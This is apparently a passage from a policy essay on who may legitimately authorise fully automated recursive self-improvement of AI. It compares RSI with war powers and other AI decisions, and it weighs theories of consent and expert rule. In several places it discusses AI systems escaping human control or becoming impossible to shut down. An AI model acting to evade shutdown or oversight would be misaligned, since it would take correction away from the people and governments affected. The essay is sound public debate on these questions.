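The other answer is that elected leaders must control armies because anyone with overwhelming force can rule people without their consent. This applies to companies as well as generals. Thompson reasons that if AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, as Amodei has suggested, the government must care about "what Anthropic is allowed to do period". Economics writer Noah Smith agrees in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, noting that Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs because a state that private citizens can defeat can no longer govern. A company might get that kind of power through RSI, so a government that waited until then to act would be too late.

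Thompson concludes that Anthropic must submit or the government will destroy it. Wiblin replies that powerful states may act this way, but that this does not make it right. He adds that a government afraid of private superweapons would have proposed rules for the whole industry, whereas this one punished a single company over a contract. Thompson's argument could also justify officials in seizing the technology for themselves, which would leave the public facing the same concentration of power, now in the hands of those officials.

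Investor Marc Andreessen made the opposite charge against Anthropic's supporters, complaining that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin answers that people can care about how a government uses its control as well as about who has it. Amodei asks Congress for rules that bind every developer but refused one customer's terms, and by Wiblin's reasoning these positions are consistent. Thompson objects that if surveillance law is out of date, Congress should change it, and an unelected executive should not decide in its place.

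He is right that Congress should change the law. But when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon bought from OpenAI, so the elected government still got to decide. If one company starts an RSI process that endangers everyone, the rest of the world cannot avoid the danger by switching suppliers. Someone who expects RSI to be just another useful technology can consistently leave it to companies, but someone who believes the developers' own predictions about its power and thinks voters should control the army cannot.

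### War and RSI compared

| | War | Full RSI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Mainly the countries fighting and their neighbors, but everyone in a large nuclear war | Possibly everyone |
| Reversibility | Governments can stop fighting, but the dead stay dead | Reversible while people can still shut the systems down, and perhaps not afterwards |
| Time to decide | Often weeks or months, but minutes for nuclear retaliation | Months at present, perhaps days if research speeds up enough |
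| Secrecy | Governments hide their plans, but not the fighting for long | A company could hide the whole process |
| Identifiable moment of decision | Usually an order to attack | Possibly none, if many small upgrades add up to it |
| Accountability afterwards | Elections and inquiries, and occasionally trials | Lawsuits, regulators and elections, if they still work |

The biggest practical difference is that military action is easier to detect than full RSI. Trump's supporters and opponents agreed that American planes had bombed Iran, and argued only about whether to call it a war. A legislature might not learn until months later that a company had begun full RSI. Full RSI also lacks a clear starting point, so a company could honestly believe that it had not yet begun. A law modeled on war powers would need to specify which act starts its time limits, such as the first training run that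 no person designed or approved, and require the company to report that act within a day or two.

Another weakness of war powers is that they give no say to foreigners, whose protection matters most in decisions about recursive self-improvement (RSI). The UN Charter does protect foreigners, but it did not stop the war on Iran.

### Whether RSI deserves at least the safeguards of war

The simplest argument for requiring a vote before recursive self-improvement (RSI) is based on its possible harm. If RSI could kill or disempower more people than any war, a society that requires a vote before a war should also require one before RSI. The usual reply is that wars certainly kill people, while experts disagree about whether RSI would kill anyone, and it might save many lives.

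Multiplying harm by probability is an unreliable way to decide which risks require a vote, because nobody can measure very small probabilities. By this method, a one-in-two-million chance of killing everyone on Earth amounts to about 4,000 deaths on average, more than the reported toll inside Iran. The same reasoning would require a vote on any experiment for which somebody could imagine a path to extinction. The case for a vote on RSI does not depend on such small probabilities. In the survey Jones cites, the median researcher put the risk from advanced AI at 5% or 10%, and even a hundredth of that would be far too large to leave to a company's judgment.

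Congress is supposed to vote on a war even when generals expect to win without losing a soldier, because nobody can be sure how a war will go once it starts. That reason applies at least as well to full recursive self-improvement.

A stronger objection to the comparison is that war involves killing people on purpose. A government that does so owes its victims a justification, whereas a developer hopes that nobody will be hurt. This moral difference makes recursive self-improvement more like building a nuclear reactor than like bombing a city. But societies don't let companies build reactors without permission either, so the difference affects what kind of public approval is needed, not whether it is needed. How far automation has gone also matters. It would be absurd to require a vote in Congress before engineers can use AI to write code, but not before a company takes people out of the process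 altogether.

The other serious objection is that war powers are a bad model because presidents evade them so easily. In the case of Iran the evasion took specific forms, and a law on RSI could guard against each:

- Trump could start without permission, so Congress had to stop him. A law could forbid full RSI until Congress approves it, so that delay and deadlock would keep the ban in place.
- He decided for himself when hostilities had ended. Under an RSI law, an outside body could judge whether a company had crossed the line.
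- Nobody clearly had the right to sue him. Congress could specify who may take a developer to court.

An RSI law would also be easier to enforce than the War Powers Resolution, because it would bind companies rather than the president, who commands the army and appoints the attorney general. A court can fine a developer or order it to stop. That advantage would disappear if the government ran its own RSI program. A president could then classify the work, brief a few members of Congress in secret and claim that national security required it, leaving legislators in the same position as they were over Iran.

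## Comparison with other AI decisions, and how they rank

Military uses aside, whether to allow recursive self-improvement (RSI) is one of several AI decisions that can affect people who have no part in making them. Others are whether to release a dangerous model, which values to train into models, whether to publish the weaknesses AI finds in cryptography, where to build data centers, and whether to give AI systems legal rights. So far, American voters have decided directly only on data centers.

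### Who makes the other decisions

Developers decide whether to release a model. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos to the public because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. No American law required the company to hold the model back. A company can withdraw a dangerous model that runs only on its own computers, but not once it has published the weights, because anyone may have copied them. Published weights could also give more groups the means to attempt recursive self-improvement, which makes it more likely that one of them will misjudge the risk.

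Developers also choose their models' values. Anthropic has consulted the public on this but decided the final wording itself. A bad choice can affect millions of users at once, though a developer can usually correct it in the next model. Correcting it would be harder under full RSI, because the model with the bad values would train its own replacement.

Companies and security agencies are still working out who may publish weaknesses in cryptography. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new way to attack a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected systems in use. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had independently found weaknesses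 in cryptographic protocols, and said these weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. This time they had consulted the US government closely on "what to disclose and when", according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

The National Security Agency had reportedly asked both companies to suspend the research. The companies appear to be continuing and argue that slowing down would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Developers give much the same reason for not pausing AI development unilaterally. The public could not vote on whether to disclose a particular weakness without first learning what it was, but elected representatives could set a general rule, such as a maximum time for keeping a weakness secret.

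Legal status is different because no company can grant it. A developer may forbid its customers to mistreat a model, but only legislatures and courts can give the model rights that bind everyone else. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood, and a declaration that the Future of Life Institute backed in March 2026 calls for a ban on it, as Dawn reports. Legal status matters to RSI because a system with a legal right to keep running would be harder to shut down.

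### What voters decided in November

On November 3, 2026, communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers (CNBC count, cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Ballotpedia, which also counted votes from earlier in the year, found that 46 of the 47 measures decided in 2026 favored tighter limits (cited in Chen, *Election results 2026*, 2026).

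Politicians and money had little influence on the result. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that citizens started more than half of the measures and that 77% of voters rejected data center development. Some communities also made their decisions hard to undo. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

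The local votes on data centers were about land, water and electricity. Monterey Park, California, banned data centers in June with 88% of the vote, and the measure's stated aims were to protect air quality, drinking water, public health and utility rates, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. In November, Janesville, Wisconsin, voted on whether to require voter approval for any project costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site, according to Ballotpedia (2026). Rules like these don't distinguish between a data center where AI designs Claude's successor and one that streams television.

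The bans have barely slowed construction so far, and a company that one town turns away can usually build in another. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expects to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027.

State and federal politicians could link decisions about building data centers to the AI work done inside them. In March, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on building data centers. MINT Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026) lists three conditions for lifting it: AI must be safe and effective, its gains must reach workers, and data centers must not raise utility prices or harm communities and the environment. Even this bill would leave existing data centers running,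 and a developer could use those for recursive self-improvement.

### The case for putting RSI first

The main reason to rank recursive self-improvement first is that it would change all the other decisions. Each new model requires a decision about its release and its values, and may find weaknesses that older models missed. If progress doubled in speed, AI would advance as much during a six-month review of one model as it used to in a year. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that coming models could improve themselves and dramatically accelerate research in biology, weapons and economics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Rep. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by calling for Congress to make reining in frontier developers its "top priority".

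Recursive self-improvement may also be hard to reverse. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 455* that fully automated AI research would mean crossing "a Rubicon into a nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". If so, a legislature might not be able to revisit this decision the next year, as it could with most other AI decisions.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) depends on earlier decisions, since it needs data centers and the model that designs a successor already has values that somebody chose. Other AI decisions are also hard to reverse. Nobody can take back published weights or a published method of breaking a code, while people might well be able to halt an RSI process in its early stages. The better argument for ranking RSI first is that full RSI could take the other decisions away from people. A system that designed its own successors would be choosing their values, and might also choose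 how to use the data centers.

### The case for other priorities

People who live near data centers already complain of higher bills and pollution, while full RSI has not happened and so has harmed nobody. Mahoney describes Black neighborhoods in Memphis that have fought pollution from an xAI facility. Those residents could reasonably object if lawmakers told them that RSI had to be dealt with before the pollution.

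Many economists are more worried about jobs. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement, *We Must Act Now*, in July 2026. They asked governments and industry to address AI's economic and social effects. Congress has little time for AI policy, so a long fight over RSI could crowd out protections that people need now.

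Some critics suspect that the companies benefit from the attention. Anthropic published its warning about self-improvement days after confidentially filing to sell shares. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the warning was "a genuine call to slow down", and that the company's evidence showed a helpful technology rather than a great leap. The timing is a reason to want outside evidence, and METR has since supplied some.

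Rules on AI self-improvement could also target the wrong thing. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, supports laws that would keep people in control of AI development. But he fears that alarm about recursive self-improvement (RSI) will lead to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as harmful, much as parts of the climate movement moved from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general. A rule confined to full RSI would largely address his concern that people define the danger too broadly.

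The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* defends *AI 2027* by rejecting the idea that governments should give a risk low priority because it is speculative or not yet immediate. This reply is persuasive on timing, because legislatures are slow and would probably act too late if they waited until the danger was certain.

### What the skeptics say

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers the best-known alternative to the fear of an intelligence explosion. In the essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to transform society gradually, as electricity did. In their view, AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. Businesses have to build products, workers have to learn to use them, and institutions have to adapt. Each step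 takes time and gives society a chance to intervene.

The essay hardly mentioned RSI, which surprised its critics. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor explained why in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They don't think RSI will produce superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI, such as a shortage of real-world data or a hospital's licensing rules, are outside the system, and a better technical design cannot remove them. But in a footnote they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if somebody achieved RSI.

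Later evidence from their own group supports part of the case. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credits for running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors clearly rejected both of the resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and when AI reviewers criticized the research design, they added caveats instead of changing it. They also left more than half of their credits unspent.

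A second model made nearly all the same mistakes on one question. Still, two papers are a tiny sample, the graders knew an AI had written the work, and developers have since released stronger models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. The comparison holds best for research whose results a computer can check, such as making training faster, but the agents failed at deciding what was worth testing and when to give up.

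Other skeptics focus on the strength of the feedback. Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The historical estimates that Chan and colleagues cite for three subfields of AI suggest the opposite, so the answer depends heavily on the data. Naam also argued in September that progress showed no sign of accelerating, but two months later METR found a clear acceleration at Anthropic. Naam had warned that forecasters repeatedly underestimate AI and that he might do the same.

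Noah Smith doubts that the argument matters much. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he argues that halving the speed of progress would delay an explosion only from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030, and that a complete halt is politically impossible. Even without an explosion, he expects steady progress to make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. If he is right, the overall pace of AI deserves more attention than RSI does. But he dismisses the extra years too quickly. Five years is enough time for several elections, a treaty and a lot of safety research, though Smith thinks alignment research could not keep up once an explosion began.

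### Where the skeptics and their opponents agree

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three people who co-wrote *AI 2027*, which had predicted an intelligence explosion. All five agree that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. They want companies to publish safety information, independent auditors to test models during training, and governments to build the expertise to follow what the industry is doing.

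Narayanan has since given RSI more importance. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said the "normal technology" framework is correct until some discontinuity, such as RSI, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. In a post that September, he argued that people will remain the bottleneck in research even if AI does every well-defined task, which is good because it keeps them in control. Because full RSI could end that control, he called it "a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than limits based on computing power or superintelligence.

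Narayanan worries about a research process that runs without people, whether or not it leads to superintelligence. Someone can therefore think an intelligence explosion unlikely and still want the law to address full recursive self-improvement before many other things.

### How 25 researchers ranked the risk

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on how experts rank recursive self-improvement (RSI). Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Of the 25, seven worked for frontier developers, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked for nonprofits.

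Twenty of the 25 participants identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews, participants described it as a "meta risk" that would amplify the others. In 17, they feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Only two participants clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, although 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Academics were generally more skeptical than people at the companies, and a professor from China reported that people there did not think an intelligence explosion was possible. If Chinese officials share that view, it will be difficult to persuade them to treat recursive self-improvement as a priority.

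The interviews don't establish that 80% of AI researchers hold this view. Field and colleagues looked for people who had published on self-improvement and related subjects, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The 157 people who did not take part may well have found the subject less interesting. Only one author sorted the interviews into themes, and Claude classified the participants' positions for the charts. The interviewer asked how RSI compared with other AI risks in general, so the answers don't show how participants would rank it against, say, publishing a model's weights.

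In ten of the interviews, participants suggested that scarce computing power would lead companies to keep their best research models for themselves. One guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. If local bans on data centers made computing power much scarcer, companies might protect the share used to build the next model by cutting the share that serves customers.

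### Red lines

Participants were split on red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments when crossed. A former frontier researcher called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A forecaster said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger. A limit based on a test score is easy to check, but a model could pass the test without being able to improve itself, or fail it and still be able to. Others thought companies' compliance would be very hard to verify, or that a limit set too early would stop useful work.

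According to the abstract, almost all participants favored measures based on transparency. The body of the paper identifies only five who clearly preferred them to fixed limits, so most may have wanted both or had no firm view.

International lists of red lines usually include self-improvement, but they don't rank it. It is one of five items in the 2024 Beijing statement, alongside seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and deceiving the people who oversee the system. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Its examples include AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorization. In early December no such agreement was close. The lists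 are good evidence that many experts want a limit on self-improvement, but they wouldn't help a government decide which red line to choose if it could negotiate only one.

### What the public puts first

Polls give little evidence of whether the public would rank RSI above jobs, privacy or electricity bills, because pollsters mostly ask about AI in general or about visible things such as data centers. In a July Fox News poll that MINT Research cites, 70% of voters opposed a data center in their community. Gallup found, according to HumanXAI (2026), that 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

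The November votes don't show it either, because people could vote against a data center but not on what a company may do with its models. Local control also suits local harms better. A town can keep out a noisy building, but it can't protect itself from a self-improving system in the next state.

### Harm, urgency and public authority

Arguments about what should come first often mix three rankings. One concerns how much harm a bad decision could do, another how soon somebody has to decide, and another how much the decision needs public authority instead of private judgment. Field and colleagues' phrase "most severe and urgent" combines harm with urgency. The six decisions come out in a different order on each:

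| Decision | Possible harm | Urgency | Need for public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RSI | Perhaps the greatest, but very uncertain | High, because a rule must exist before a company is ready | Very high, with little in place |
| Releasing a dangerous model or its weights | Very great for the most capable models | High before each such release | High, but developers mostly decide |
| Training values | Widespread, usually correctable | Moderate, higher once models train successors | Moderate, mainly for outer limits |
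| Publishing cryptographic weaknesses | Great if attackers can use them | Sometimes a matter of days or weeks | High, though officials must work partly in secret |
| Building data centers | Mostly local, and already happening | High where a company is about to build | High, and local governments already have it |
| Granting AI legal status | Small now, perhaps large later | Low | Complete, since only the state can grant it |

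RSI ranks first on harm only for readers who think it could realistically lead to a loss of control. Those who share Naam's doubts might rank the release of a dangerous model's weights higher. On urgency, a serious flaw in a widely used code would have to come first until it was fixed, even if RSI mattered far more in the long run.

The case for public authority is strongest for RSI. It meets Ovadya and colleagues' conditions for handing over a decision, because its effects could be large and outsiders can't easily avoid them. Releasing a dangerous model's weights can also meet those conditions, but customers, rivals and officials can see a release and react to it, whereas a company could begin full RSI without anyone outside knowing. Even OpenAI, in a September statement that Narayanan quotes, accepted that whether to proceed with fully autonomous RSI must depend partly on "informed democratic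 choices".

Lawmakers with limited time can act without settling all three rankings. The reporting and audits that Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team jointly support would help with dangerous releases as well as RSI, and would show whether the bottlenecks skeptics describe were slowing RSI. Requiring them would take far less of Congress's time than creating a licensing system, and would leave towns free to decide about their own land and water.

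## What would make the decision legitimate

Reporting and audits would give lawmakers better information about recursive self-improvement, but wouldn't give anyone the right to permit it. Political theorists disagree about what gives someone that right. Their criteria include whether people agreed to the decision, who had a say in it, whether the procedure was fair, how good the results are, and whether people can still challenge and reverse the decision.

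Public trust is a poor test of legitimacy for RSI because AI can influence what people believe. The sociologist Max Weber counted a regime as legitimate when the people living under it believed that it was, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). His definition helps predict whether people will obey, but a developer could meet it by using a chatbot to persuade voters to trust the developer, and would still have no right to endanger them. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* raises the possibility that AI systems shape people's preferences so deeply that nobody can tell what the people in a democracy really want.

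### Who has to agree

John Locke argued in 1690 that nobody comes under another person's political power without consenting to it. David Hume replied that most states began in violence and that their subjects had never consented. Some of Locke's defenders treat living in a country as tacit consent to its laws. Immanuel Kant asked instead whether everybody could have consented to a law, even if nobody did.

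Neither idea works well for RSI. Someone who hates a country's laws can try to leave, but nobody could move out of reach of a system that had escaped human control. Kant's test is clear in extreme cases, since hardly anyone could agree to a large risk of death so that one company could beat another by a month. But a woman with incurable cancer and her healthy neighbor could reasonably disagree about a 1% risk, and the test does not settle who should prevail. Requiring everyone's actual consent would give each of eight billion people a veto, which amounts to a permanent ban.

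The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it, but it doesn't require them all to agree. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates this with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms, but only Texas and the US government have authority over him, and neither uses it. If a company started full RSI in California, people in other countries would likewise be affected by a decision they couldn't influence.

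The philosopher Robert Goodin takes the all-affected principle furthest. Whom a decision affects depends partly on what people decide, so nobody can list the right voters beforehand. Goodin concludes that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might affect them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but objects that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates. That objection is serious for school budgets and parking rules, but it matters much less for RSI, where the possible harm extends to everyone.

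A rival principle gives the vote to everyone subject to the law, which would leave an American decision to people in America. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) finds problems even with the most credible version of this principle. The principle fits recursive self-improvement badly, because people who never have to obey an American law could still die if the law is too lax.

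*The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes* argues that people should get more votes the more a decision affects them. For a decision on recursive self-improvement, this might give extra weight to the young, who have the most years to lose, and to the very ill, who have the most to gain from faster medical progress. Those two groups could well vote in opposite directions.

Other critics doubt that votes are the best protection. Anna Stilz points out that a minority can have votes and still lose everything it cares about, and that giving outsiders a say can stop a community from living by its own values. Joseph Carens, who writes about immigration, thinks that what governments decide matters more than who takes part in the decision. A legal limit on the risk from RSI that a company may impose on foreigners would probably protect a Kenyan better than one vote in eight billion.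 Fung and Gray also describe weaker forms of influence, such as giving outsiders a right to speak before a decision and requiring officials to examine how it would affect them. An American agency could do both without a world parliament.

Future people can't speak for themselves in this decision. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that the all-affected principle does not require including them, because present decisions cannot affect people who will live several generations from now. A common argument for this conclusion is that today's choices change who will be born, so distant people can't complain that a different choice would have been better for them. Even if that is right, it does not apply to children already alive, who would live with the result longest. No institution represents future people in decisions about RSI. Wales has a commissioner for future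 generations, but the office can only advise Welsh public bodies.

### Fair procedures and good results

Some theorists think people will never agree on what counts as a good outcome, so only a fair procedure can give the losing side a reason to accept the result. David Estlund objects that flipping a coin is fair too. Thomas Christiano's work suggests the reply that people publicly treat one another as equals only in a democracy. Estlund wants a procedure that finds good answers more often than chance would, and the case for believing it does so must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view.

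Jeremy Bentham judged laws by whether they made people happier. In Joseph Raz's more recent version, people should obey an authority if doing so helps them act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgment would. Most patients treat drug regulators this way, because they have good reason to avoid harmful drugs but can't test drugs themselves.

Democracy may produce good results as well as fair ones. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, if each of 101 voters independently has a 55% chance of picking the better of two options, the majority will pick it about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, it almost always will. But if each voter has only a 45% chance, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further. Nobody knows whether voters' chances of choosing correctly on RSI would be above or below 50%. The result also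 depends on voters making their mistakes independently, which they wouldn't if many of them had asked the same chatbot.

Philip Pettit cares most about whether anyone holds unchecked power over other people. On his view, citizens need a share of control over their government, including ways to challenge what it does. A mediocre decision that people can challenge and reverse may therefore be more legitimate than a better one that they can't.

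### The case for expert rule

Plato wanted those who know best to govern. The philosopher Jason Brennan defends a modern version of this view, in which ignorance or incompetence about politics can justify denying people authority over others. The argument is unusually strong for recursive self-improvement. Careless voters normally help to choose something like a bad tax policy, but here a careless majority might get everyone killed, including those who voted the other way.

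Estlund replies that knowing the right answer doesn't give anyone authority over others. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs and still have no right to perform it by force. Cristina Lafont adds that citizens who must defer blindly to experts are no longer governing themselves. Raz answers that such objections show only that knowledge is not enough for authority, not that rulers can do without it. He has a point, since an assembly that ignored the evidence on a model's behavior would have a weak claim to obedience. But the passengers have already agreed on where they want to go, while experts deciding on RSI would also be choosing the goal, because they would have to judge how much risk the benefits are worth.

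Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter raise the harder case of an emergency, in which the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is strong, and the democratic process is failing. RSI may threaten enough lives, and Congress has passed no law to limit it, but experts disagree too widely about the danger for the evidence to count as strong. The emergency argument therefore cannot justify letting experts start full RSI on their own authority. It better supports letting them stop it, because the public can later reverse a halt.

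The standards conflict when a decision has to be made quickly. Ten scientists could rule on a new model in a week, and might be right more often than any electorate, but almost nobody would have consented to their ruling. A global assembly would represent far more of the people at risk, but it might not decide until after the developer had replaced the model.

### One request, four deciders

In an invented example, a California developer wants a new model to choose, run and judge most of its experiments for six months. People would still approve each large training run. The developer estimates a 0.5% chance of disaster, while outside assessors estimate 2%.

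Under company approval, the safety team makes its case, the board accepts the 0.5% estimate, and the model starts work within two weeks. The assessors publish their higher figure but can't stop the work. The board knows the model better than anyone, but it is judging a request the company expects to profit from.

Anthropic might refuse such a request today if it left people with too little understanding of the work. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes Amodei as saying that the company does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. But Anthropic can revise that judgment without anyone else's agreement. Olson's *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance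 that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Anthropic cannot treat its customers' purchases as consent to that danger, because they are paying for things like help with a spreadsheet.

**A national agency** spends 11 weeks on the request and sees all the evidence. It rejects the company's estimate and requires staff to be able to explain every change the model makes to the training recipe. The assessors think this lowers the risk to 0.8%, and the agency grants three months. It publishes its reasons, the company can sue, and Congress can change the law. But the officials have to decide for themselves that 0.8% is acceptable, and nobody outside the United States has a say.

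Suppose the agency must follow terms set by a citizens' assembly. The year before, 150 randomly chosen citizens limited the acceptable risk to 0.5% and required companies to renew permission every 60 days. The assessors estimate a risk of 0.8%, so the agency has to refuse. The company returns with a narrower plan that bars the model from working on anything that affects its successor's values. The assessors now estimate 0.4%, and the agency grants permission for 60 days. Experts still estimate the risk, but citizens have decided how much of it to accept. Lafont's objection to blind deference also applies here, because everyone else has to obey 150 strangers. Congress could largely answer it by debating the assembly's terms and voting on them.

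Under a US–China body, Chinese officials agree to consider an American company's request only if a Chinese developer gets the same permission. Eight months later, the two governments approve 60 days for one company on each side. By then the American company has a newer model and has to apply again. The delay is frustrating, but neither government has had to worry that the other would start first.

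Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane propose three tests for international institutions that are not fully democratic. The institution must not contribute to grave injustice, must do better than any obvious alternative, and must follow its own rules. The US–China body might pass all three, but it would fail the third if the two presidents approved the request in exchange for a cut in tariffs.

| Standard | Company | National agency | Agency under an assembly's terms | US–China body |
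|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Fails | Weak, through elected representatives | Stronger, if Congress adopts the terms | Weak for Americans, weaker for Chinese citizens |
| A say for all affected | Fails | Fails for foreigners | Fails for foreigners, unless the assembly is global | Fails for about four-fifths of humanity |
| Fair procedure | Fails, because the company judges its own request | Meets it, if companies don't capture the agency | Meets it, if the assembly hears both sides | Fair between the governments, but not between people |
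| Good results | Best information, but a strong motive to underestimate risk | More balanced, but slower | Similar, with a public limit on risk | Best at preventing a race, but may block useful work |
| Contest and reverse | Only the company can reverse it | Courts and Congress can | They can, and permission soon lapses | Either government can withdraw, but individuals can't appeal |

### Dividing the decision

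No single decision-maker passes every test of legitimacy, so it makes sense to divide the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most proposals for legitimate global government divide authority between nation states and specialized international institutions. For recursive self-improvement, legislatures could set limits, an agency could apply them, citizens could deliberate on and review the results, and a treaty could set minimum restrictions that every member must enforce.

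An American law might forbid full RSI but allow a model to run most of a company's research for up to 60 days at a time, with the agency ruling on each request. Every year a citizens' panel would examine what the agency had allowed and what had gone wrong, and Congress would have to vote on the panel's recommendations. The treaty would commit other countries to the same ban and require each government to report the permissions it gave. Officials could then act within weeks, while elected representatives and informed citizens decided how much risk was acceptable.

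Such an arrangement could give everybody a veto, which would block many good requests. So only the agency should rule on individual requests, while the other bodies set and revise its rules. Responsibility could also become unclear. After an accident, the agency could blame the law, Congress could blame the panel's advice, and all of them could point out that the treaty allowed it. Publishing the reasons for each permission, with the name of the official who signed it, would make it harder to shift blame.

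People in countries outside the treaty and future people would still have no say. The law could provide for a public advocate to argue for both groups and to appeal against permissions. An advocate they did not choose is a poor substitute for a vote, but somebody would at least have the job of raising their objections. Congress could create the American parts of this system before the treaty is in place.

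### Whether a majority may risk its power to decide again

Even if all these bodies agreed to allow full recursive self-improvement and most voters approved, they might be authorizing something that no later majority could undo.

In a 1936 lecture, the Dutch constitutional lawyer George van den Bergh defended banning antidemocratic parties. On one reading, his argument is that democracy is a process of self-correction. Even if voters can't recover a monument they had demolished, they can change their minds and build another, but abolishing democracy would take away their means of correcting the decision. A democracy may therefore refuse to abolish itself, even when most people want it to. John Stuart Mill had argued similarly that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery.

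The jurist Hans Kelsen disagreed, because he thought that a democracy that tried to preserve itself against the will of its majority had already stopped being one. *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* (2026) connects his view with current debates, such as whether Germany should ban the party Alternative für Deutschland. Kelsen's worry is reasonable when the people protecting democracy decide who its enemies are. It has less force against a limit on RSI, because the limit would silence nobody and a later majority could repeal it.

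Voting for RSI also differs from voting to abolish elections, because it only creates a chance of losing control. A state that could never take such a chance could not keep an army, since an army might seize power. The legitimacy of the vote depends on how large the chance is and whether people can still stop the process. A majority can reasonably permit 60 days of supervised research that it is confident it can halt. It has a much weaker right to permit a process that might soon be impossible to halt, because that would take the choice away from everyone who voted no and everyone too young to vote.

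A constitution could make that second kind of permission harder to give. Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. A similar rule for full RSI would give voters time to reconsider and would stop a government from winning approval in one frightening week. But even two large majorities can't consent for foreigners or children. The safest rule is to forbid full RSI until developers can show that people could still stop it, and showing that may take a very long time.

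If a rival goes ahead, a country that refuses to let AI improve itself can also lose its power to decide. This is a good argument for a treaty but a weaker one for starting first, since an American system that escaped control would take the decision away from Americans too.

### The dispute over handing control to AI

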